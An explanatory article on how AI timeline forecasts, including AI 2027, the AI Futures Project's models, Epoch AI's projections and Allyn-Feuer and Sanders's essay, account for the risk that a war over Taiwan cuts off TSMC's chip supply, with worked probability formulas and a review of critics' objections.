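# How AI Timeline Models and Scenarios Treat the Risk of War over Taiwan

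## Taiwan's role in AI chip supply and how a forecast can treat a war

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Many timelines are based on projections of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialized chips, and nearly all of the best ones pass through factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its own. The Chinese government has never ruled out taking it by force. A war there could stop the growth in compute that these timelines project, so anyone who publishes a timeline is making an assumption about that war, even if they don't mention it.

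### From design to data center

The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends finished designs, such as Blackwell, to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC also makes AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. In its factories (fabs), TSMC builds circuits on a round slice of silicon (a wafer), then cuts the wafer into dies. Each generation of the process (a node) has a name such as N4 or N3, and a lower number means a newer node.

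An AI die is of little use without fast memory beside it. Companies such as Micron in the United States and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), then joins dies and memory stacks in a single package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC fabricates the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Server makers then mount the chip on a board, and a data center operator installs it. The chip depends on Taiwan for two of these steps, wafer fabrication and packaging.

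Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking vary widely. Bloomberg Economics, in a February 2026 study of Taiwan Strait scenarios, gives the island 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (the kind that calculate, as opposed to memory), using 2024 data. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites 92% for a slightly earlier date. Manufacturing capacity does not shift that quickly, so the two figures probably define "most advanced" differently. Epoch AI's figure of about 90% measures TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication, including at its fabs outside Taiwan.

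All three numbers include processors for phones and laptops. An AI forecaster needs the share of AI chips that cannot be finished without Taiwan. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) puts the share of leading AI chips produced there at "virtually all."

TSMC's plant in Arizona is the main exception, though so far a partial one. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the first fab there has made N4 chips in volume since late 2024, and that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. Estimates of the plant's monthly wafer output conflict, so Apple's figure is the firmest measure available, but it can't be converted into a number of AI chips, which each use far more silicon. The second fab will make N3 chips. *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call") (张,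 2026) reports that TSMC has brought forward the start of volume production there to the third quarter of 2027. The company aims to have a third fab in production by the end of the decade, and on December 4, 2026 it broke ground on a fifth without giving a production date.

TSMC already makes Blackwell dies in Arizona, but Nvidia has to send them to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before they can be used, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of the first American-made wafer. TSMC began early construction of an Arizona packaging fab only in 2026. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the state, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026).

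The packaging date may matter more than the wafer dates. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If a war closed the Taiwanese fabs, fabs elsewhere could in principle switch from phone chips to AI chips and cover more of the need than their size suggests, but packaging has no such reserve. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth." Wafers have become scarce too. Earlier in 2026 Wei quoted a customer who called TSMC's silicon the bottleneck, so the 12% share has probably risen.

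Buyers also can't switch foundries quickly. Wei estimates that choosing a new foundry, testing a design on its process and reaching volume production takes about five years. He has an interest in customers believing that, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which urges those customers to build up Intel and Samsung as rivals, also says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. A new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC is still expanding mostly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six overseas. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judged in August 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC has since added $100 billion to its Arizona plan, bringing it to $265 billion, but the production dates announced so far give little reason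 to change that estimate.

### What invasion, blockade and quarantine do to exports

People who speak of "a war over Taiwan" can mean quite different events, and these differ most in what happens to the fabs.

In an invasion, China lands forces to take the island. Bloomberg Economics expects such an attack to open with missile strikes, along with cyberattacks or cuts to undersea cables that could leave the fabs without power and other utilities. Many military targets are near industrial sites, so some damage to the fabs may be unavoidable, and engineers may refuse to work under siege. China would probably close the sea and air routes as well. Exports would stop at once, and they would not resume with peace if the fabs were wrecked. Stratechery notes that missiles alone could destroy the fabs, even without a landing.

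A blockade uses military force to cut off sea and air traffic but leaves the buildings standing. It stops finished chips from leaving and fuel and materials from arriving, so the fabs may go idle. Bloomberg Economics estimates that global chip inventories would run out within weeks. It models a year-long blockade for ease of comparison, though it expects that one side would break the blockade or call it off much sooner. Recovery could begin once the blockade ended, but fabs that had stood idle might need months to resume exports. Based on Epoch AI's production lags, a line restarting with blank wafers would take roughly four months to ship an AI chip.

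A quarantine is milder than a blockade, and its effect on chip supply is much harder to estimate. China would claim a legal right to inspect traffic, probably send its coast guard to do it, and turn back some vessels or require planes to declare their cargo. Chip exports might continue almost as before, or China might single out chips bound for American data centers. Bloomberg Economics describes customs inspections as a less aggressive way to begin a blockade and gives no separate estimate of the chips lost. It estimates that a general rise in tension, which could include more Chinese control over what moves around the island, would reduce world output by 0.2% in the first year, compared with 5.3% for a full blockade. A probability of "blockade or quarantine" therefore combines events that could halt the supply of AI chips with events that might barely affect it.

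### New chips and chips already installed

A war would stop the flow of new chips, but those already in data centers in the United States and elsewhere would still work. Developers could keep using them to train models, shift computing power from serving customers to research, and improve their algorithms.

Developers would still have their installed chips, but their compute would stop growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year. If the supply of new chips stops completely, then after one year developers have half the compute they would otherwise have had, and after two years a quarter. In general, if the stock would have grown by a factor of g each year, the shortfall after t years is a factor of g to the power t. The faster the growth a forecaster expects, the further a stoppage would leave compute below the forecast.

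Stored chips would soften this only briefly. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that TSMC checks its customers' progress on data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. Chips that go straight into use add to the total computing power in operation but leave little in reserve. Estimating how long a stoppage would delay a given level of AI is a separate step, and the answer depends on how much of AI progress comes from new compute.

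### Five ways to treat the risk

A forecaster can leave Taiwan out. If the forecast extends a past trend in compute, it still assumes there will be no war over Taiwan, because the data come from years without one. Readers cannot tell whether the forecaster judged the risk negligible or never considered it.

Stating that a forecast assumes no war takes one sentence and is better than leaving the assumption unstated. The result is a conditional forecast, which applies only if there is no war. An all-things-considered forecast, the forecaster's final view after allowing for what the model leaves out, would also need a probability of war and some idea of how a war would change the date. Readers of a conditional forecast have to supply both themselves, and people who repeat the headline date tend to leave out the condition.

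Some forecasters take the probability of AI by a given year and multiply it by the probability that no war occurs. This is correct only if a war would make AI by that year impossible, which is a strong claim when a large stock of chips is already installed and the date is only a few years away.

The fuller method gives war its own branch, with its own AI dates:

P(AI by year T) = (1 − p) × P(AI by T without war) + p × P(AI by T with war)

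Here p is the probability that a war begins before AI has reached the stated level, and long enough before year T that the chips already installed would not suffice. So p depends on T, and a forecaster cannot copy it from an estimate for a different period. If the yearly hazard rate h (the chance of war in a year, given that none has happened yet) is constant over the n relevant years, then p = 1 − (1 − h)^n. For example, an invented rate of 4% a year gives a probability of about 18% over five years.

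Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of war, p, is 20%, and that the chance of AI by year T is 50% without war and 20% with it. The branch formula gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. A forecaster who ignored war would publish 50%, and one who multiplied that figure by the probability of no war would publish 40%. The error from ignoring war is always p times the gap between the two branches, here 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. Ignoring war is therefore harmless when war is improbable in the years that matter or would hardly change the date.

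The last treatment lets AI progress change the probability of war, whereas the others treat war as an outside shock unrelated to AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the case for this link. Taiwan's chip industry once gave China a reason for restraint, since war would cut off its own supply, but American export controls have weakened that reason by denying China the best chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they would have a motive to act before fabs in Arizona could replace Taiwan's, because closing Taiwan's fabs would slow the United States down. Stratechery reasons similarly and concludes that the United States should keep China dependent on TSMC.

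The link is plausible, but nobody in this exchange quantifies it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to remain the main factor in any Chinese decision. They add that China's economy is fragile, that its army's readiness is in doubt, and that Beijing may regard talk of AGI as hype. Vision of Humanity notes that China still receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, so it still has some economic reason for restraint.

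Even a modest link between the chance of war and the pace of AI changes the forecast. The same invented numbers can be split between two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, the chance of AI by year T is 80% without war and 20% with it. In the slow world, it is 20% either way. The average without war is still 50%. If war has a 20% chance in both worlds, the overall chance of AI by year T is 44%, as before. If the chance of war is instead 30% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, the overall chance of war is still 20%, but the chance of AI by year T falls to 41%, because war is now more likely in the world where AI would otherwise come soon.

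The branch formula still holds in this case, but its inputs change. Among the futures that stay peaceful, the chance of AI by year T is about 46% instead of 50%, because peace is now weak evidence that AI progress was slow. A forecaster who thinks AI progress makes war more likely therefore cannot combine the odds of war from one source with the peacetime AI date from another as if the two were independent.

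## Compute projections and timeline models

The branch formula requires the probability of AI by a given year if there is no war. The main quantitative models provide roughly this by projecting how much compute developers will have, or how fast AI's measured abilities will grow, and deriving a date. Some explicitly assume no war or supply disruption. Others don't mention these risks, even where TSMC's capacity determines the pace of the whole projection.

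### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published AI 2027, a scenario that runs from 2025 to the end of 2027. Five supplements support its numbers. According to AI 2027's *Research* page, they cover compute, timelines, the speed of progress once AI can do AI research, the goals that AI systems might acquire, and security against theft. The group published no supplement on war or geopolitics.

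The compute supplement gives the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* that the stock was about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would reach 100 million by December 2027. This requires the stock to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Dean gets roughly this rate by multiplying yearly growth in chip efficiency, or performance per unit of chip area (a factor of 1.35), by yearly growth in the total area of AI chips produced (a factor of 1.65).

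The efficiency figure extends a historical trend that Epoch AI measured. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans for its Rubin chip, which he expected to have six times the raw performance of an H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, in line with the trend. Much of Rubin's advantage over the previous chip comes from TSMC, whose move from its N4 process to N3 Dean credits with a 1.7-fold improvement.

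To project chip production, he looked for the manufacturing step that would limit it most. He ruled out wafers through 2027, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined capacity on the relevant processes in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were tighter constraints. He expected manufacturers to double their raw capacity in both each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives production growth of about 1.65 times a year. After 2027, he expected wafers to become the limit and growth to slow to about 1.25 times a year.

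Both factors therefore depend on TSMC. Dean treats the company as a limit on how fast capacity can grow and never considers that capacity might fall. The words "Taiwan", "war" and "disruption" do not appear in his text, and neither does any form of "geopolitics". He does expect the United States to enforce its export controls poorly and smugglers to bring large numbers of chips into China, so that China keeps around 12% of the world's compute. In his model, export controls and smuggling affect who gets the chips but not the total supply.

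### The AI Futures Project's timelines

The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The headline forecast explicitly assumes no large catastrophe, such as nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and "no significant supply chain disruptions."

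The last assumption covers most of what matters about Taiwan, although the word "Taiwan" does not appear here either. A blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would violate this assumption, while a quarantine that let AI chips through might not. The headline forecast is therefore conditional, but it gives no probability that the condition will hold.

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models. The first extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The trend comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The second model starts from the date when AI reaches top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work at an AI company. This model assumes that compute growth slows by half from 2029, because companies will find it hard to keep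 raising their spending. Neither model includes the possibility of a sudden loss of chips.

Each forecaster then adjusted the results to reach a final forecast that took other factors into account. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2028 in the second model to 2030, and that of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic write that the final forecasts also reflect "geopolitics and macroeconomics," so the risk of a war over Taiwan could be one reason for the later dates. However, they don't state how much weight any single factor received, and the only war they mention is a nuclear one. They also leave unclear whether the final forecasts drop the three assumptions.

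Lifland's later account suggests that war had little to do with it. When the group replaced both models in December 2025, he recalled that he had shifted his previous forecast later "due to unknown unknowns," meaning errors in the model that he could not identify. The replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts the date of an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding work. It projects that growth in compute will slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy.

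Lifland again moved his median later, from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons are the chance of unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and he lists his other adjustments in a separate supplement. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo explains at length why he kept the model's median and widened the range around it. Neither mentions war or Taiwan in the post.

The dates then moved sharply earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines slightly further and added methods based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The largest change came in November, when METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making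 progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

| Published | Milestone | Median from the models | Forecasters' final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2027 and 2028; Jurkovic: 2027 in both | Lifland: 2030; Jurkovic: 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Lifland: late 2030 | Lifland: mid-2032; Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
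| April 2026 | Automated Coder | | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | All: likely in 2027 |

The milestone in the last row, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is harder to reach than the ones above it. It is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel has also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

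The headline forecast for 2027 assumes only "no substantial deliberate slowdown." A war over Taiwan is not a deliberate slowdown of AI, so on a plain reading the forecast covers futures both with and without a war. The headline no longer includes the April 2025 clause about supply chains. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the model itself, and they call for an international agreement to slow development.

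Because the date is so close, leaving out an exception for war makes little difference to the forecast, at least if the chance of war doesn't depend on AI progress. At the invented rate of 4% a year from the previous section, the chance of a war by the end of 2027 is just over 4%. Even if a war made the milestone impossible, a forecast of 60% would fall by less than 3 percentage points. The actual drop would be smaller, since developers would keep their installed chips and the AI Futures Project attributes most of the progress toward AGI in its simulations to better software.

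That reasoning is weaker if AI progress itself makes war more likely. The group runs tabletop exercises in which players act as companies and governments in an AI race. "Sometimes Taiwan gets invaded," according to the AI 2027 website, and a few exercises end in a world war. The exercises are not forecasts, and players may escalate more readily than real leaders would, but they show that the group considers an invasion a plausible result of the progress it predicts. The timeline models it describes in these posts predict AI ability from compute and research, but they don't include the possibility that rapid progress raises the chance of losing the chips.

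### Longer-range projections

The omission is harder to excuse in forecasts that reach further ahead. An early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the method, Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, defined as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She adjusted for expected improvements in algorithms and projected when developers would have that much compute. Her median was 2050.

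In a forecast of this type, the date is when compute crosses a threshold, so an interruption in chip supply delays the date directly. A 4% yearly chance of war would add up to 71% over thirty years, but that is also long enough to rebuild a chip industry somewhere else, so an early war might barely change a median of 2050. The expected delay is likely to be greatest for dates roughly three to ten years away, when several years of risk have accumulated and other countries have had little time to replace Taiwan's fabs.

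Epoch AI has published projections in that range. GATE, its economic model of automation, also uses the idea of a compute threshold, but adds a feedback loop. Investment in AI allows more tasks to be automated, automation increases economic output, and the extra output pays for more investment. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for AGI.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results are conditional forecasts that depend on the model's structure and the values a user chooses, not Epoch AI's own predictions. With the default settings, 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes to developing AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of some of the forces at work. A reader who wants to know how a war would change the 2034 date would have to specify the war and decide how the loss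 of fabs, which more money could not quickly replace, would limit the supply of chips.

In a separate projection, Epoch AI expects the number of AI models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. The projection is meant to help regulators who set rules by training compute, since a threshold that covers a handful of models today may cover hundreds later. A long halt in the supply of new chips before 2030 would keep that number lower, so regulators who rely on the projection are also assuming that the supply will continue.

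The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, measures compute by the electricity that AI data centers can draw. It puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 and about 370 GW by 2031. It projects that growth will slow from around 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips.

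They check the result against the number of these machines. They assume that chipmakers will have about 700 by 2031, which could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, the total would be 390 to 430 GW, a little above the forecast. The calculation uses a world total, so it treats a machine in a Taiwanese fab the same as one in Arizona.

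The words "Taiwan", "war" and "disruption" do not appear in this forecast. "Geopolitical" appears once, in a passage about the leverage that a continent gains from owning compute. The omission is surprising because the forecast discusses strategic dependence, including the risk that foreign companies or governments might restrict Europe's access to AI. It breaks down the world's data centers by region, giving the United States a little under 70% in 2031, China 15% and Europe about 5%, but it doesn't break down where the chips are made. Europe could own 15% of the world's compute, as it does in the scenario's more hopeful ending, and still get no new chips during a blockade.

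Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's April 2025 compute forecast, which projected 435 GW by 2030, and lowers it in line with the group's newer work. Europe 2031 notes that it can use the compute numbers without accepting the group's other predictions about AI, but it also adopts the assumption that supply is never interrupted. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore not evidence that both teams considered a war and dismissed it.

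### Epoch AI's analysis of the Iran war

Epoch AI was much more specific when an actual war threatened the supply chain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published in April during an uncertain ceasefire, considers what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rates each part of the supply chain by its risk of disruption and its importance to AI.

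| Part of the supply chain | Cause of disruption | Risk | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabs in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the US | Energy prices | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and Asia outside the Gulf | Energy prices | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf states | Attacks and fear of attacks | Medium to high | Medium |
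| Investment from the Gulf states | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

The low rating for Asian fabs is based on a calculation that TSMC can afford much more expensive electricity. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its power from liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. The closure disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of this gas, and prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%. But the 25,000 gigawatt-hours TSMC used in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption, would have cost less than 3% of its revenue at average industrial prices. Epoch AI concludes that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, its government would probably supply the fabs before other industries.

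The same reasoning applies to helium. Chipmakers use the gas to cool wafers, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Persian Gulf. Experts expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers for the remaining supply. Funding was more exposed, because Gulf investors had reportedly put $300 billion into AI. Epoch AI still judged this funding significant but not critical, because it came to tens of billions of dollars a year in an industry whose capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. It expected a long closure to slow some data center projects without derailing the growth of compute.

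The analysis shows that the fabs were safe in this case because they could outbid other buyers for gas and helium that were scarce but still on sale. Outbidding others would not help in a blockade of Taiwan if tankers could not get through. Epoch AI thought it would take a "truly catastrophic" energy shortage to stop the fabs, and a full blockade would cause something close to that. In a version of the table for Taiwan, the risk to the fabs would move from low to high, in the row that already has the highest importance.

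Epoch AI did not make that version. Its conclusion assumes that the conflict does not escalate dramatically, and the author writes that spillovers "to other theaters" could change the picture "in ways I can't model here." The war had already begun, so the author did not need to estimate its probability. The table covers only the supply chain and does not estimate how much compute would be lost or how far any AI date would move. A forecaster would need all three estimates for Taiwan. Still, the author describes the work as relatively quick research by someone with no expertise in war, so people who model AI could evidently work through the consequences part by part.

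### The case for leaving war out

Neither Dean nor Europe 2031 mentions a war over Taiwan, so neither gives a reason for omitting one. The AI Futures Project defends its method in general terms. It argues that a model should include the most important factors but cannot include everything, and that its main value is to set out the forecasters' reasoning so that others can inspect it and change the numbers. The forecasters then use their judgment to adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out.

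This division of labor is sensible. Past trends in compute or task length don't include a stoppage of Taiwan's exports, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of one, and a model that included every possible disaster would be hard to follow. But the approach only works if someone carries out the second step for war. Lifland and Jurkovic mention geopolitics in their second step but give no number for it, and Lifland's explanation of his adjustment in the December 2025 post doesn't mention geopolitics.

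Lack of data alone is a weak reason to leave out the risk of a blockade, because these forecasters estimate other things they know little about. The April 2025 forecast, for example, depends partly on how long a task, on METR's scale, an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland's estimate was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. An estimate of the yearly chance of a blockade would hardly be less certain.

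A better defense is that war may matter less than the models' other errors. In December 2025, Lifland expected the Automated Coder in mid-2032. Eleven months later, he thought a more advanced AI would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence about the pace of progress caused that change of about five years, not the start or end of a war. A programming mistake in the April 2025 model had shifted its median by about nine months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Taiwan's chip exports had not been cut off, so the shortfall had other causes. A modeler with limited time could reasonably work on these other errors first.

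This is a better defense of the median than of the rest of the distribution. A small chance of a war that would delay AI by years has little effect on the middle of a forecast but more on its late end. The defense also doesn't help anyone planning for the war itself, such as a government deciding how many chips to stockpile. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* includes a request for forecasts that assume such a war.

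The existing models can already do part of that work. In Dean's projection, factories produce 25 million H100e in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, so most of the world's compute at the end of 2027 was made that year. If all production stopped at the start of 2027, the stock would stay at 40 million instead of reaching 100 million. Dean expected the leading company to use 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, or up to 20% of the total. If production stopped and the company still reached a 20% share by renting or buying chips from others, it would have 8 million, about half of what he projected but twice its average for 2026.

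A stoppage would reduce the compute available even in a forecast that ends within a year, but by less than the loss of new chips suggests, because the leading company could take a larger share of existing chips. How this changes the projected AI date depends on how badly researchers need compute for experiments. Dean thought they would need more of it as AI made research labor plentiful, and he expected experiments to take 35% of the leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024.

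The AI Futures Project's model uses projected compute as an input, so someone could replace its smooth projection with one that stops growing in a chosen year and compare the resulting dates. Some of the group's revisions suggest how sensitive those dates might be. Compared with the April 2025 model, slower projected growth in compute and staff delayed the projected arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year, and counting the compute used for experiments delayed it by about another year. These were modest changes, and compute kept growing in both cases, so the delays can't be extrapolated to a complete stop in growth.

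These dates also differ in whether they can be combined with the odds of war. The April 2025 model medians assume no supply disruption, so they fit the peacetime branch of the formula. The forecasters' final views from the same month don't fit it, because they already allow for geopolitics to an unstated degree, and adding a separate probability of war could count the same risk twice. The November 2026 forecast is ambiguous, since its headline excludes a deliberate slowdown but not a war.

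## Forecasts that give war its own probability

A few forecasters have included an explicit probability of war in their AI forecasts. The most detailed of these forecasts is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had earlier studied semiconductor physics and advised chip companies.

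They define transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions that must hold for such an AI to exist by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities.

| Condition | Estimate | Total if this condition were certain |
|---|---|---|
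| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 0.7% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
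| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The product of the ten estimates is 0.4%. The last column shows that product divided by each estimate in turn. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been certain of peace, their forecast would have been 0.57%. Certainty that running costs would be low enough would have raised it much more, to 2.5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived the 70% for war from two estimates, a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI, which leaves a 70% chance that it doesn't. Their main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they expected to drastically reduce TSMC's output of AI chips for many years. But the 40% covers any severe war, so it isn't their estimate of the odds of an invasion.

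They also assumed that war is more likely in a world on its way to transformative AGI than in the world in general. Their figure therefore partly accounts for a link between AI progress and war, but it combines wars linked to AI with wars that have nothing to do with it.

The 70% multiplier includes the quarter of severe-war futures in which AI still arrives on time. The calculation is therefore the branch formula, with the chance of AI in the war branch set at a quarter of the peacetime chance.

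The same paper gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, with a war factor of 90%. This factor is milder than the one for 2043, even though it covers 57 more years in which a war could start, presumably because a delay of several years seldom matters when decades remain. It still lowers the forecast by more percentage points, because the probability it reduces is much larger. Without the war factors, the 2100 forecast would rise by nearly 5 points, to about 46%, and the 2043 forecast by less than 0.2 points.

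### Objections to the war factor

One reader objected that the paper gave too much weight to TSMC, because Samsung was only about one generation behind, Intel was perhaps two behind, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its leading graphics chips. Sanders, who answered many of the comments, agreed that the world could build transformative AGI without TSMC, but thought that losing the company would delay it by a handful of years.

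He reasoned that Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and that Samsung would have to get out of contracts with its existing customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs, make new masks (the stencils for the circuit patterns) and fix early production problems. Even after that, Samsung would need new fabs to serve all of TSMC's former customers, and investors might hesitate to pay for them while the war could still spread.

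He also doubted that Nvidia could outbid everyone else for scarce capacity. In 2023, Apple would probably have paid more because it earned so much from its devices. By 2035, Nvidia might be the largest chip designer in the world, but it might then already be using most of Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's, leaving it nothing to switch to.

Sanders has the stronger argument. TSMC's chairman has since given a similar estimate for changing foundries, and packaging is also a bottleneck. Samsung and Intel are a good reason to expect a delay rather than a permanent stop, but the war factor requires only a delay.

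Another critic asked what the 70% represented and why the forecast multiplied by it, since a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders replied that it was the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, and that most wars wouldn't. He thought that if AGI was likely to come in the last five or ten years before 2043, a delay of a few years might have a 50% chance of pushing it past that date.

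That answers the objection, but it also means the factor depends on the deadline as much as on the war. The same delay would matter little to someone who expected AGI in 2030 and was forecasting whether it would exist by 2043. The 50% is also lower than the paper's 75%, perhaps because a severe war could do more than close TSMC's fabs. Using 50% throughout would raise the war factor to 80% and the total to 0.46%, which would not change the paper's conclusion.

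Several readers thought the method was bound to give a low number, citing what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who splits an event into many steps can forget that success at one step makes the next more likely, or that the event could happen by another route. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection, writing that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." They said they had guarded against the fallacy by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. Their 46% for chip and power production, for example, was far above what they would have given without assuming progress in AI.

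One critic argued that they had not done this consistently for war, because the war factor applies to a world that has already expanded chip production massively, where Taiwan should matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and acknowledged that they might have relied too much on where fabs were in 2023. Since then, chip production has grown quickly, but TSMC is still expanding mostly in Taiwan, which supports the original estimate more than Sanders did in his reply.

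Another criticism was that the list includes only the harm a war could do to AI progress. War might also speed AI up, for instance if governments funded it as they once funded nuclear weapons. One commenter gave a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by about 2030, since the chip industry would then have time to recover.

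Another commenter calculated how much such helpful surprises would raise the total. He proposed three: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs from a brilliant but expensive AI, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for AI companies. If each had a 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on track, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be above 3%. Sanders agreed that including them was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

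The commenter conceded that the comparison isn't quite symmetrical. On the paper's assumptions, most worlds that reach the goal by 2043 barely make it, while most others miss it by many years, so a setback changes the outcome more easily than a lucky break does. Still, when a forecast is as low as 0.4%, a small chance of an unexpected gain matters far more than whether the war factor is 70% or 100%.

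### The estimate after the progress of 2025 and 2026

The paper's headline claim is now very hard to defend. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast gives AI roughly even odds of beating top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That alone would not meet the paper's definition, which also requires low running costs and capable robots. But if expert-level AI arrived in 2028, companies would have about fifteen years to cut its costs and build the robots, and could use that AI to help.

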